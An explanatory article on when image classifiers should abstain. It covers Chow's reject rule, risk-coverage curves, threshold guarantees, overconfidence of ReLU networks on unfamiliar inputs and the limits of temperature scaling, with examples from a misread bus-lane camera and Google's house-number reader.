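# When a classifier should decline to answer: abstention and low confidence outside the training domain

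## What it means to use a classifier outside its training domain

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one answer from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and the software behind a traffic camera identifies each mark on a number plate as a letter or digit. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and their makers test them on further examples of the same kind. In use, a classifier also receives kinds of input that the examples did not represent, and it still returns an answer from its list. Engineers can instead build a classifier that sometimes returns no answer, which they call abstention or rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work on this idea from 1970 and earlier.

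A well-documented case occurred in the English city of Bath in 2021. Bath and North East Somerset Council sent a £60 penalty notice to David and Paula Knight, who live about 120 miles away in Dorking, accusing them of driving in the bus lane on Argyle Street. Neither had been in the city that day, according to ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021). The enclosed photograph showed no vehicle, only a woman walking along the lane in a top printed with the word KNITTER, which the council's system had matched to the Knights' personalised plate, KN19 TER. Paula Knight supposed that nobody had looked at the picture. The fine had risen to £90 by the time the couple contacted the council, according to Shah (2021) in *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top*, and staff laughed and waived it.

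Any explanation of how seven letters became five letters and two digits is partly guesswork, because *Incident 171* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the system's maker as unknown. One possible mechanism is found in other plate readers. The current UK format has two letters, two digits and three letters, and the reader described in Mobeen's *Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) uses that format to correct its output, changing an I in a digit position to a 1. That would explain the third character. Mobeen's table has no rule for a T in a digit position, and a rule in *PatrolVision* (2025), which describes a reader for Singaporean plates, would turn the T into another 1, so the 9 requires some further misreading. The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021) noted that the strap of the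 woman's bag partly covered the word, which may have caused that misreading.

Corrections like this make sense for text from a real plate, where an I in the third place is almost certainly a 1. When the text comes from something else, they can turn a word into a valid registration with a real owner. The UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said of the case that "when the tech fails it's precisely wrong" (*The Camera That Mistook a Woman’s Jumper for a Car*, 2021).

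### How a classifier arrives at an answer

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Google built to transcribe house numbers from street photographs, so that its maps could place buildings correctly. The system is a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and, for each position in the house number, produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

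Raw scores can be negative or very large, and a last step called softmax converts them into shares that behave like probabilities. For each class,

share = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all classes.

*Softmax Regression*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example in which a classifier for cats, chickens and dogs gives a picture the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives shares of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier's answer is chicken.

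Training uses the same shares. For each training picture, the program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the labelled class's share. If the picture above is labelled "chicken", the penalty is 0.37; if it is labelled "dog", the penalty is 2.30. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. With the label "chicken", a step raises the chicken score and lowers each of the other two in proportion to its share. After many such steps over many pictures (tens of millions of transcribed street numbers, in Google's case), the labelled class usually gets most of the total.

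Now suppose someone shows the animal classifier a teapot, and every score is five lower than before, at -4.0, -2.8 and -4.7. The picture appears to have far less in common with any of the three animals, but the shares are still 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all by the same amount cancels out in the division. The shares therefore lose any information the raw scores held about the absence of all three animals.

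If the ten digit scores are nearly equal, softmax gives each digit a share of about 0.1, and such a low top share is a useful warning. But it indicates doubt only about which digit the input is, on the assumption that it is one. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this assumption the closed-world assumption and traces it to both the arithmetic and the training. The shares must sum to one, and every training example pushes the share of its labelled class towards one, however poorly the example represents that class.

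Designers can loosen the assumption by removing the competition between classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, replaces a softmax over five classes with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so all five can be low at once. Designers can also add "none" as a possible answer. The Google reader does this to a limited extent. Besides its digit classifiers, it has a classifier for the length of the number, with seven possible values (0 to 5, and "more than 5"). A length of 0 effectively means "no number here".

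How well an extra answer of this kind works depends on the examples used to train it. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that a network can be trained with an "other" class on known distractions, but nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, add that the class is hard even to define, and that a network would have to be much larger to capture its variety. They accept that a "none" class might give reasonable results on a small problem such as character recognition, which counts in favour of the length classifier. The digit classifiers have no such class. In training, each learns nothing from images in which its digit is absent, yet it computes ten shares for every image.

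### Four ways to leave the training domain

The training domain of a classifier is the range of inputs, conditions and answers that its training examples represent. For a house-number reader, that might be daylight photographs of front doors and gateposts in a dozen countries, showing numbers of one to five digits. A test score measures performance only within this domain. Shafaei and colleagues stress that a low error rate on one population of images is not by itself an estimate of the error rate on another, where the answers can be arbitrarily bad without further assumptions.

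An input can fall outside the domain in several ways, and they call for different responses.

In the first case, a number looks unusual but is still perfectly readable. For example, a house-number reader trained only on daytime images might receive a photograph taken at night, or one of a door with wrought-iron numerals. This is called covariate shift. The inputs look different, but the rule that links input to answer is the same, so a wrought-iron 7 is still a 7. The reader should answer, because a correct answer exists and the picture contains enough information to find it, but its makers have to test whether it can. The Google reader correctly transcribed numbers set diagonally or vertically, and some that another program had blurred after mistaking them for number plates. However, those images came from the same collection as its training data, so they are better evidence of how wide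 a training domain can be than of how well a reader works outside it.

A photograph with no number in it, such as a crop of a doorbell or a word on somebody's sweater, is a new-class input because none of the digits is right. The only correct response is to abstain, or to return "no number" if the list includes it. Without such an entry, the reader still returns digits. Shafaei and colleagues describe text-recognition systems, trained only on images of text, that keep producing text from regions where there is none. KNITTER is also a new-class input, although a plate reader can recognize every letter on the woman's top. The system needed a way to detect that the letters were not a plate, however well it read them.

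In other photographs, the house has a number, but motion blur, glare or a delivery van across half the gatepost obscures it. A correct answer exists, but several numbers fit the pixels equally well, so the classifier should abstain. More training does not solve this. Hendrickx and colleagues class it under ambiguity rejection, which covers regions where the available features do not settle the answer, and contrast it with novelty rejection, which covers inputs too unlike the training examples. Softmax can handle missing evidence rather well if the training images included blurred ones. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry garment with a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt. The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. Abstaining here also does a map-maker little harm. Street View cars may photograph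 the same house many times, Goodfellow and colleagues note, so a later picture can supply what this one lacks.

In the last kind of departure, the image stays the same but the correct answer changes. Eastern Arabic numerals, common on Egyptian streets, write five as a small oval, which a reader trained on British doors has learned to read as zero. Shown a plaque in Cairo that bears only that mark, it returns 0 with high confidence, and the mark may be as clear and familiar as any in its training set. The reader should abstain until its makers have labelled new examples and retrained it, but nothing in the image would show that it should. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures would be unchanged, so inspecting them could not reveal the switch. Detecting such a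 change requires information from outside the image, such as a record of which country the camera was in.

These departures can also occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as independent axes, so a sweater photographed at night departs to some degree on both. Research papers name these departures inconsistently. The 2024 paper uses "semantic shift" only for new categories. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses both "concept shift" and "semantic shift" to mean new categories, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for changes in the labels more broadly and "concept shift" for cases where the same input takes a different label, as with the Egyptian five.

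A single alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not sort the cases correctly. It would go off for the wrought-iron 7, which the classifier should try to read, but not for the oval in Cairo, which the classifier should decline to read.

### Measuring abstention

A classifier that can abstain has two parts, one that picks an answer and one that decides whether to release it. The second part usually uses a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The most common choice is the largest softmax share. For a whole house number, the Google reader multiplies the share for the length by the share for each digit. If the length classifier gives 0.98 to "three digits" and each of the three digit classifiers gives 0.97 to its best guess, the whole number scores about 0.89.

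The system abstains when its score falls below a threshold, which the system's developers set according to how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In Mobeen's test on traffic video, the average score for reading a license plate was 0.414, while he considers a threshold above 0.95 necessary for fully automated law enforcement.

Two quantities describe the performance of a classifier that can abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), f is the classifier and g is the selection function, where g(x) equals 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of g(x). When every mistake counts equally, selective risk is the probability that f(x) is wrong given that g(x) = 1.

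Suppose that a house-number reader receives 100 photographs. With no threshold, it answers all of them and gets 14 wrong. Its makers then set a confidence threshold of 0.9, and the reader answers only the 80 photographs that meet it. Four of those answers are wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 4 out of 80, or 5%. By declining the other 20, the reader avoids ten wrong answers but also loses ten right ones.

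Coverage and selective risk both depend on the mix of photographs used to measure them. Suppose ten pictures of sweaters are added to the hundred, and six of them score above 0.9. This is plausible, since Shafaei and colleagues found a threshold on softmax shares unreliable for catching such images. With the same threshold, the reader now answers 86 of 110 inputs, so coverage barely moves, from 80% to 78%. But ten of the 86 answers are wrong, so selective risk more than doubles, to about 12%.

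## When declining is better than answering

In the earlier example, the threshold prevented the house-number reader from giving ten wrong answers, but also ten right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer. If a refusal does a tenth as much harm, the threshold reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 14 errors to six, because four errors remain and the 20 refusals count as two more. If a refusal does half as much harm, the total is 14 with or without the threshold, and if it does more than half, the threshold increases the total.

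### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best policy for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, part of the online bibliography VisionBib, credits Chow's paper with introducing rejection into classification. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel.

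Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d. For a given image, let p be the probability that the most probable answer is right. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, and any less probable answer has a higher one. Declining costs d whatever the image shows. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as declining when 1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently when

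p ≥ 1 − d.

The total cost is the sum of the costs for each image, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each image also gives the lowest expected total. Chow also proved, without assuming any costs, that a rule of this form makes the fewest errors among all policies that decline the same share of inputs.

For real costs, d is the extra cost of declining divided by the extra cost of a wrong answer, both compared with a right answer. If a wrong house number costs a delivery firm £5 and a person charges 50p to read a declined photograph, d is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9. With ten possible digits, the most probable one has a probability of at least 0.1, so the classifier should always answer if d is above 0.9. With two possible answers, that limit is 0.5.

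Chow's 1970 paper illustrates the tradeoff between errors and refusals with two equally common classes, A and B, and a single measurement. The measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for class A, and between 0.5 and 2.5 for class B. Only the range from 0.5 to 1 is ambiguous. It contains three-eighths of all inputs, and A is twice as likely there as B. Answering "A" throughout that range produces errors on one-eighth of all inputs. Declining there eliminates those errors but adds three refusals for each error avoided, so it is worthwhile only if d, the penalty for a refusal as a fraction of the penalty for an error, is less than a third.

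The 1957 paper also treats some mistakes as more serious than others. Chow notes that reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is easy to spot. The machine then calculates the expected loss for each possible answer and for declining, and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

All of this depends on knowing p. Chow assumed that the designer knew how often each character occurs and how printing flaws and electrical noise distort it. He also made the closed-world assumption that every mark was one of the characters on the list. The rule therefore works well for a smudged 3 that could be an 8, but it doesn't cover a word on a sweater.

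### The risk-coverage curve

In many applications, nobody can convincingly estimate the cost d. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener had earlier set explicit costs aside for this reason and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead.

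A risk-coverage curve shows that trade-off. To draw one, an engineer runs the classifier on labelled test images and sorts its answers by confidence score. The engineer then accepts the answers one by one, starting with the most confident, and plots the share of images accepted so far against the error rate among them. Each point on the curve corresponds to a possible threshold. At the far end, the classifier answers everything, and the curve reaches the classifier's ordinary error rate.

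*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives the figures for such a curve. Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and automobile, and tested it on 10,000 further images. His confidence score is the largest softmax share. The last column, calculated from his counts, gives the proportion of wrong answers among the images declined in each row but not in the row above.

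| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Wrong among newly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | – |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 18.5% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 1.8% |

The first thousand refusals remove 425 errors, while the last two thousand remove only 35. Chow proved in 1970 that the optimal rule always has diminishing returns like these. An image at the threshold has a probability d of being misread, so declining a few more such images avoids d errors per refusal. As the threshold rises, d falls, and each further error takes more refusals to avoid. The table is therefore a rough guide for someone who knows the costs. If d is 0.1, it makes sense to decline the first two groups, in which 42.5% and 18.5% of answers are wrong, and to answer the third, in which 5.5% are wrong, so coverage should be near 80%.

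Chow also concluded from the same reasoning that, if the probabilities are correct, an engineer can calculate the error rate by counting how many inputs the classifier declines at each threshold, without checking any answers. This would save a great deal of labour, because someone has to inspect an answer to know that it is wrong, whereas refusals can be counted automatically. But the method is unreliable when the probabilities are only estimates. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell found that it understates the error rate when the designer has had to estimate the classifier's parameters.

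Modern networks show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. On a separate set of 1,000 images, the largest softmax share of Gogulapati's network averaged 0.981, but the network was right only 92.4% of the time. If the shares had been accurate probabilities, it would have made about 19 errors, but it made 76. The network is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Using its shares in Chow's formula would therefore put the threshold in the wrong place.

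The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem because it depends only on how the score ranks the images. If a network consistently gives 0.99 where 0.9 would be accurate, the order stays the same. For this reason, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses softmax shares to rank images and takes no position on whether they are probabilities.

The curve is also a fair way to compare two confidence scores on one classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax shares with MC-dropout, which repeats the calculation with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and treats variation in the results as a sign of doubt. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network's error rate was 10% when it used softmax shares to choose which images to decline, and more than 20% when it used MC-dropout. The network's answers were the same in both cases,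 so the difference came from which ones it withheld.

### Google's street-number reader

Google's street-number reader is a good test of these ideas because a wrong number on a map does more harm than a missing one. A wrong number sends somebody to the wrong building, which Goodfellow and colleagues note users find time-consuming and frustrating. A missing number leaves the map no worse than before, and another photograph, a better reader or a paid transcriber can supply it later. The team therefore recommended judging such a system by its coverage at a fixed accuracy, and chose 98%, roughly the accuracy of human operators. A reading earned no credit for being partly right, since a map that shows 176 is little help to a visitor looking for number 175.

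The reader's confidence score for a number with n digits is the product

P(number) = P(length is n) × P(first digit) × … × P(nth digit).

The system assumes that street numbers have at most five digits, so its length classifier includes an output for "more than 5". Very few numbers are that long, but without this output the system would have to transcribe a six-digit number as a shorter one, and the map would show a wrong address. With it, the system can decline instead. Goodfellow and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, which is to let the system produce its best five-digit guess and rely on the threshold to discard it. They expect this to work in most cases because such a guess should have a low probability. The extra output covers only numbers that are too long, which the team could plan for because they knew about the problem in advance.

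Their paper gives an idealized example in which the photograph shows the number 175. The length classifier assigns probability 0.9 to three digits and 0.09 to four, because the edge of the door looks a little like another digit. The first digit is a 1 with probability 0.9 or a 7 with probability 0.1. With the same odds, the second is a 7 or a 9, and the third is a 5 or a 6. The reading "175" so has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656. The next most likely readings, 775, 195 and 176, have about 0.073 each. The four-digit reading 1751, which treats the door edge as a 1, has only 0.013.

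"175" is nine times as probable as any alternative, but it still has a 34.4% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule, the reader should return it only if declining is more than about 0.344 times as bad as an error. For a map-maker who can wait for another photograph, declining is probably less bad than that, so the reader should leave the number out even though its best guess is correct. Each of the four judgements behind the number is fairly confident, but the probability that all of them are right is lower, and it falls further as numbers get longer. A five-digit number with 0.9 for every part would score only 0.53.

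Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge for the digits. In a real photograph, the errors may share a cause, such as a blur that makes every digit hard to read. If each of the four parts is right with probability 0.9, the whole number is right 90% of the time when the errors always occur together, but only 60% of the time when no two ever do. The 0.656 figure is therefore uncertain, which is another reason to set the threshold by checking real readings against labels.

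On a public set of house-number photographs, the model transcribed 96.03% of the complete numbers correctly, which the team considered too inaccurate for a map. With a confidence threshold, it answered 95.64% of the photographs and was 98% accurate on those. For every 10,000 photographs, it declined 436 and cut its errors from 397 to about 191. Nearly half of the declined readings would have been wrong, compared with about 4% of all readings.

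Google's internal photographs were harder to read. They came from more than 12 countries, and some numbers included characters other than digits. The reader got 91% of them right. Coverage was 89% at 98% accuracy and 83% at 99% accuracy. Per 10,000 photographs, the first threshold declined 1,100 and avoided about 720 errors, or roughly two errors for every three refusals. The stricter threshold declined another 600 and avoided about 95 more errors, or roughly one for every six additional refusals. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but they follow the pattern Chow predicted. The stricter threshold makes sense only if a gap in the map does less than about a sixth as much harm as a wrong number.

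Some of the counted errors were mistakes in the labels. Human operators had typed in the numbers they saw in larger images, and the automatic cropping sometimes cut off a digit. Other pictures contained two numbers, which the operators had entered as one. The system could read such a picture correctly and still be marked wrong, so its true accuracy was probably somewhat higher than reported. It was accurate enough for Google to use it to transcribe close to 100 million street numbers worldwide.

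### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 98% accuracy on one set of photographs may give 97% on the next because the first set happened to contain fewer difficult ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that accounts for this chance variation. The method needs a trained classifier, any confidence score, and a labelled sample of fresh images. The user chooses a target selective risk and a small probability, δ, that the true risk will exceed it.

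The calculation starts with a single threshold. In the earlier example, the reader answered 80 photographs and got four wrong, an error rate of 5%. The true rate, over all the photographs it might have received, could well be higher. If it were 8%, for instance, four or fewer errors in 80 would be unremarkable. At about 11%, a result that good would occur only one time in 20. The user can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 11%. In general, for k errors among n answers, the upper bound is the value of b that solves

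Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. More labels bring the bound closer to the observed rate. With 40 errors among 800 answers, the observed rate is still 5%, but the bound falls to about 6.5%.

The method then searches for the threshold that gives the most coverage while keeping the bound within the target. It sorts the sample by confidence and tries the middle score as a threshold. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more images; if not, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 images takes 13 steps. Each step also adds a chance that the bound is wrong, so the method divides δ by the number of steps and uses that smaller value each time to keep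 the combined chance of failure below δ.

A weak point in this argument is that the published proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, even though the labels help determine which threshold the search tries next. Gogulapati more cautiously fixes all the candidate thresholds before looking at any label in the sample, and divides δ by the number of candidates.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method with δ set to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. They set a target error rate of 1% and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold. On another 5,000 or so, the network answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network answered only 21% of images with a target of 2%.

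However, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reports a bound for its CIFAR-10 result that looks too low. The chosen threshold accepted about 3,900 of the first 5,000 images, with about 31 errors. With δ at 0.001, divided over 13 steps, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The sample therefore does not support 99.9% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. The measured error rate of 0.92% is still good evidence, because it comes from separate images.

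Gogulapati's figures agree with the formula. He used 1,000 labelled images, a target error rate of 5% and an overall confidence of 95% across 315 candidate rules. The score was entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax shares are spread. The chosen threshold accepted 846 of the images, and 15 of those answers were wrong, giving an observed error rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 4.03%. On the 10,000 test images, the network answered 84.8% and got 2.05% of those wrong. The gap between 2.05% and 4.03% is wide because there were few labels and many candidate rules. With only 250 labels, coverage fell to 70.8%. A weaker score, based on an image's distance from typical members of its predicted class, could not meet the target with 250 labels, so the system would have had to decline everything. These results come from a single network and a single collection of images.

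*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) adapts Geifman and El-Yaniv's search to decide which identifications of molecules to accept, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) sets out the same guarantee for programs that label data automatically. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gets its guarantee from a limit on how much the chosen threshold can depend on individual examples. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained the classifier to classify and to refuse at the same time, which gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than adding a threshold after training.

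The guarantee covers an average over many inputs. A house-number reader with a selective risk of 2% overall might still get 20% of its answers wrong in one small country, if few of the photographs come from there. The guarantee also holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, and the calculation does not check this. For a house-number reader, the same distribution means the same mix of countries, cameras, weather and stray objects.

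In the earlier example, ten added pictures of sweaters were enough to break this condition. The 80 answered photographs had given an upper bound of about 11% on the selective risk, but the added pictures raised the actual risk to 11.6%. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, found the same kind of failure in language models that choose from a list of options. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate using the models' highest probability as the score, but the actual rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests on changed data, depending on the model. A map-maker who sends the cameras to a new country therefore needs labelled photographs from that country before relying on the old threshold.

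## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, but not always far enough for the threshold to remove them, partly because softmax only compares the scores of the known classes with one another. A change in the mix of inputs therefore does more harm than it would if the threshold removed every unfamiliar input.

As the teapot example showed, softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it makes no difference if they are all low. One answer can then get a very high share. Suppose someone shows a digit classifier a round doorbell, and its circular outline gives the digit 0 a raw score of -2, while each of the other nine digits scores -7. The share for 0 is

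1 ÷ (1 + 9 × exp(−5)) = 0.94.

A high share of the probability means that the input resembles one of the listed answers much more than the others, but it may still not resemble any of them closely.

Ordinary training does little to prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. To lower its penalty on pictures of digits, a classifier has to learn features that separate one digit from another, such as a closed loop with no tail, which distinguishes 0 from 6 and 9. If the training set contains no doorbells, calling a doorbell a zero never adds to the penalty, so the classifier does not have to learn what distinguishes the two.

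### Confidence far from the training data

For a large family of neural networks, confidence can approach 100% as the input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

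A classifier with a single input illustrates how confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 2 in every training example, with class A more common above 1 and class B more common below 1. The classifier uses one ReLU to score each class, max(0, x − 1) for A and max(0, 1 − x) for B.

| x | Score for A | Score for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
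| 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 99.995% |

Within the training range, confidence never exceeds 73%, which is reasonable if the two classes overlap there. At 11, far from every example, confidence is nearly 100%. The examples between 1 and 2 determined the slope of A's score, and the score keeps rising at the same rate beyond them.

An image has thousands of inputs, but the argument is similar. The ReLUs divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Now multiply all the pixel values by a growing factor α, so that the input moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.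 From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. If class k has the fastest-rising score, its share is

1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−(g_j × α + c_j))),

where the sum covers the other classes, g_j is the difference between the rates for k and class j, and c_j is a constant. As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the share tends to one. The proof requires one class to have the fastest-rising score without a tie. This is true in almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights in the region.

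Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, do become less confident on inputs far from the training examples. Their scores depend on an input's distance from those examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so a network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. To test whether the effect still matters for valid images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the values back to the permitted range. For a network trained on SVHN, a public collection of house-number photographs, the median factor needed to reach that confidence was 28. After clipping, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Multiplying by 28 pushes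 about 96% of the values in a noise image to full brightness, so the network was classifying almost entirely white images as digits with high confidence.

Ordinary photographs are a fairer test. The same network's top share averaged 0.98 on house numbers and 0.73 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Despite this drop, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the house numbers also accepted 34.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. When the team swapped the two collections, the network trained on CIFAR-10 did worse, accepting 78.3% of the house numbers at a threshold set in the same way.

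The team also tried to lower confidence through training. They added noise images to the training set and penalized confident answers on these images and on nearby variants chosen to produce the highest confidence. The house-number network then accepted only 14.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and its error rate on house numbers stayed at 3.5%. The method barely helped the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look similar but show other kinds of objects. The network accepted 71.1% of them, down from 71.5%. Another approach is to use a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, which need not rely on softmax shares.

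### What unfamiliar images do to a threshold

Suppose a house-number reader uses a threshold that gave 98% accuracy at 95.64% coverage, the figures for Google's reader on public photographs. It receives 1,000 images, of which 900 resemble those photographs and 100 show no number at all. If half of the 100 score above the threshold, the reader reports a number for 50 images that have none.

Of the 900 ordinary images, the reader answers about 861 and gets 17 wrong. It also answers 50 images that contain no number, all incorrectly. In total, about 67 of its 911 answers are wrong, so accuracy drops from 98% to about 92.6%. The reader and its threshold have not changed, and it is as accurate on real house numbers as before.

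Accuracy depends on how many unfamiliar images arrive and how many pass. If 35 of the 100 passed, roughly as in the test of the house-number network on CIFAR-10, accuracy would be 94.2%. If 78 passed, as in the reverse test, it would be just under 90%. Accuracy would stay at 97% only if no more than about nine passed. If ten of the 1,000 images had no number and half of those passed, accuracy would still be about 97.5%. These figures are not estimates for Google's own reader, which can return a length of zero.

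An operator who does not check the answers would still see refusals rise from about 44 per 1,000 images to 89. That might prompt an inspection, but a week of fog could cause the same rise, and the 50 worst answers would be among the accepted ones.

### Why recalibration does not fix this

In a well-calibrated classifier, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an engineer groups the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

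The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before softmax:

share = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all classes.

The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled images held back from training. A value above 1 makes the shares more even. In the earlier cat, chicken and dog example, T = 2 lowers the chicken's share from 0.69 to 0.52. The answer is still chicken, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

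The correction is a single number, fitted to the overconfidence in one set of images. Suppose 1,000 photographs of house numbers have a corrected confidence of 0.9, and 900 of the readings are right. If 500 pictures of doorbells also score 0.9, only 900 of the 1,500 answers at that level are right, or 60%. Relabeling 0.9 as 0.6 would understate the classifier's accuracy on house numbers. No correction that uses only the confidence score can fix this, because the doorbells and the house numbers have the same score.

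The theorem about ReLU networks still applies after temperature scaling. In the one-dimensional example, T = 2 halves the lead at every point, so confidence reaches 99.995% at x = 21 instead of x = 11. With a larger T, confidence would still reach that level, but further out.

### Measurements in new conditions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence in classifications of satellite and aerial images changes as the images deteriorate. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 encoders, which are programs that convert an image into a list of numbers. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity, to test images from four collections. On clean images, the classifiers were right 84% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where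 cloud covered the whole image. Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, so almost every classifier became overconfident.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images from each collection, did not help. For encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the calibration error at the middle level of cloud was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it, an average gap of about 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Averaging five separately trained classifiers reduced the error somewhat. A Gaussian process, a classifier designed to represent its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

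Declining the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the damage grew. For the most overconfident encoders, the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set. The accuracy gain somewhat understates the value of abstention when few answers are right. If only 15% are right, even declining the best possible 10% would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with about nine on the clean images.

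Lehmann and colleagues also compared the whole risk-coverage curve with the best possible one. The average gap grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud. Random refusals would give gaps of about 0.15 and 0.37, according to a rough calculation from the accuracy figures. So confidence was much less useful under cloud, but it still ranked the answers better than chance.

Overconfidence was worse with specialized encoders. Those trained on satellite and aerial images had a larger average calibration error than those trained on ordinary photographs at every severity of every kind of image damage, though the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. The specialized encoders' output also changed less as images deteriorated, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the groups also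 differ in size and design.

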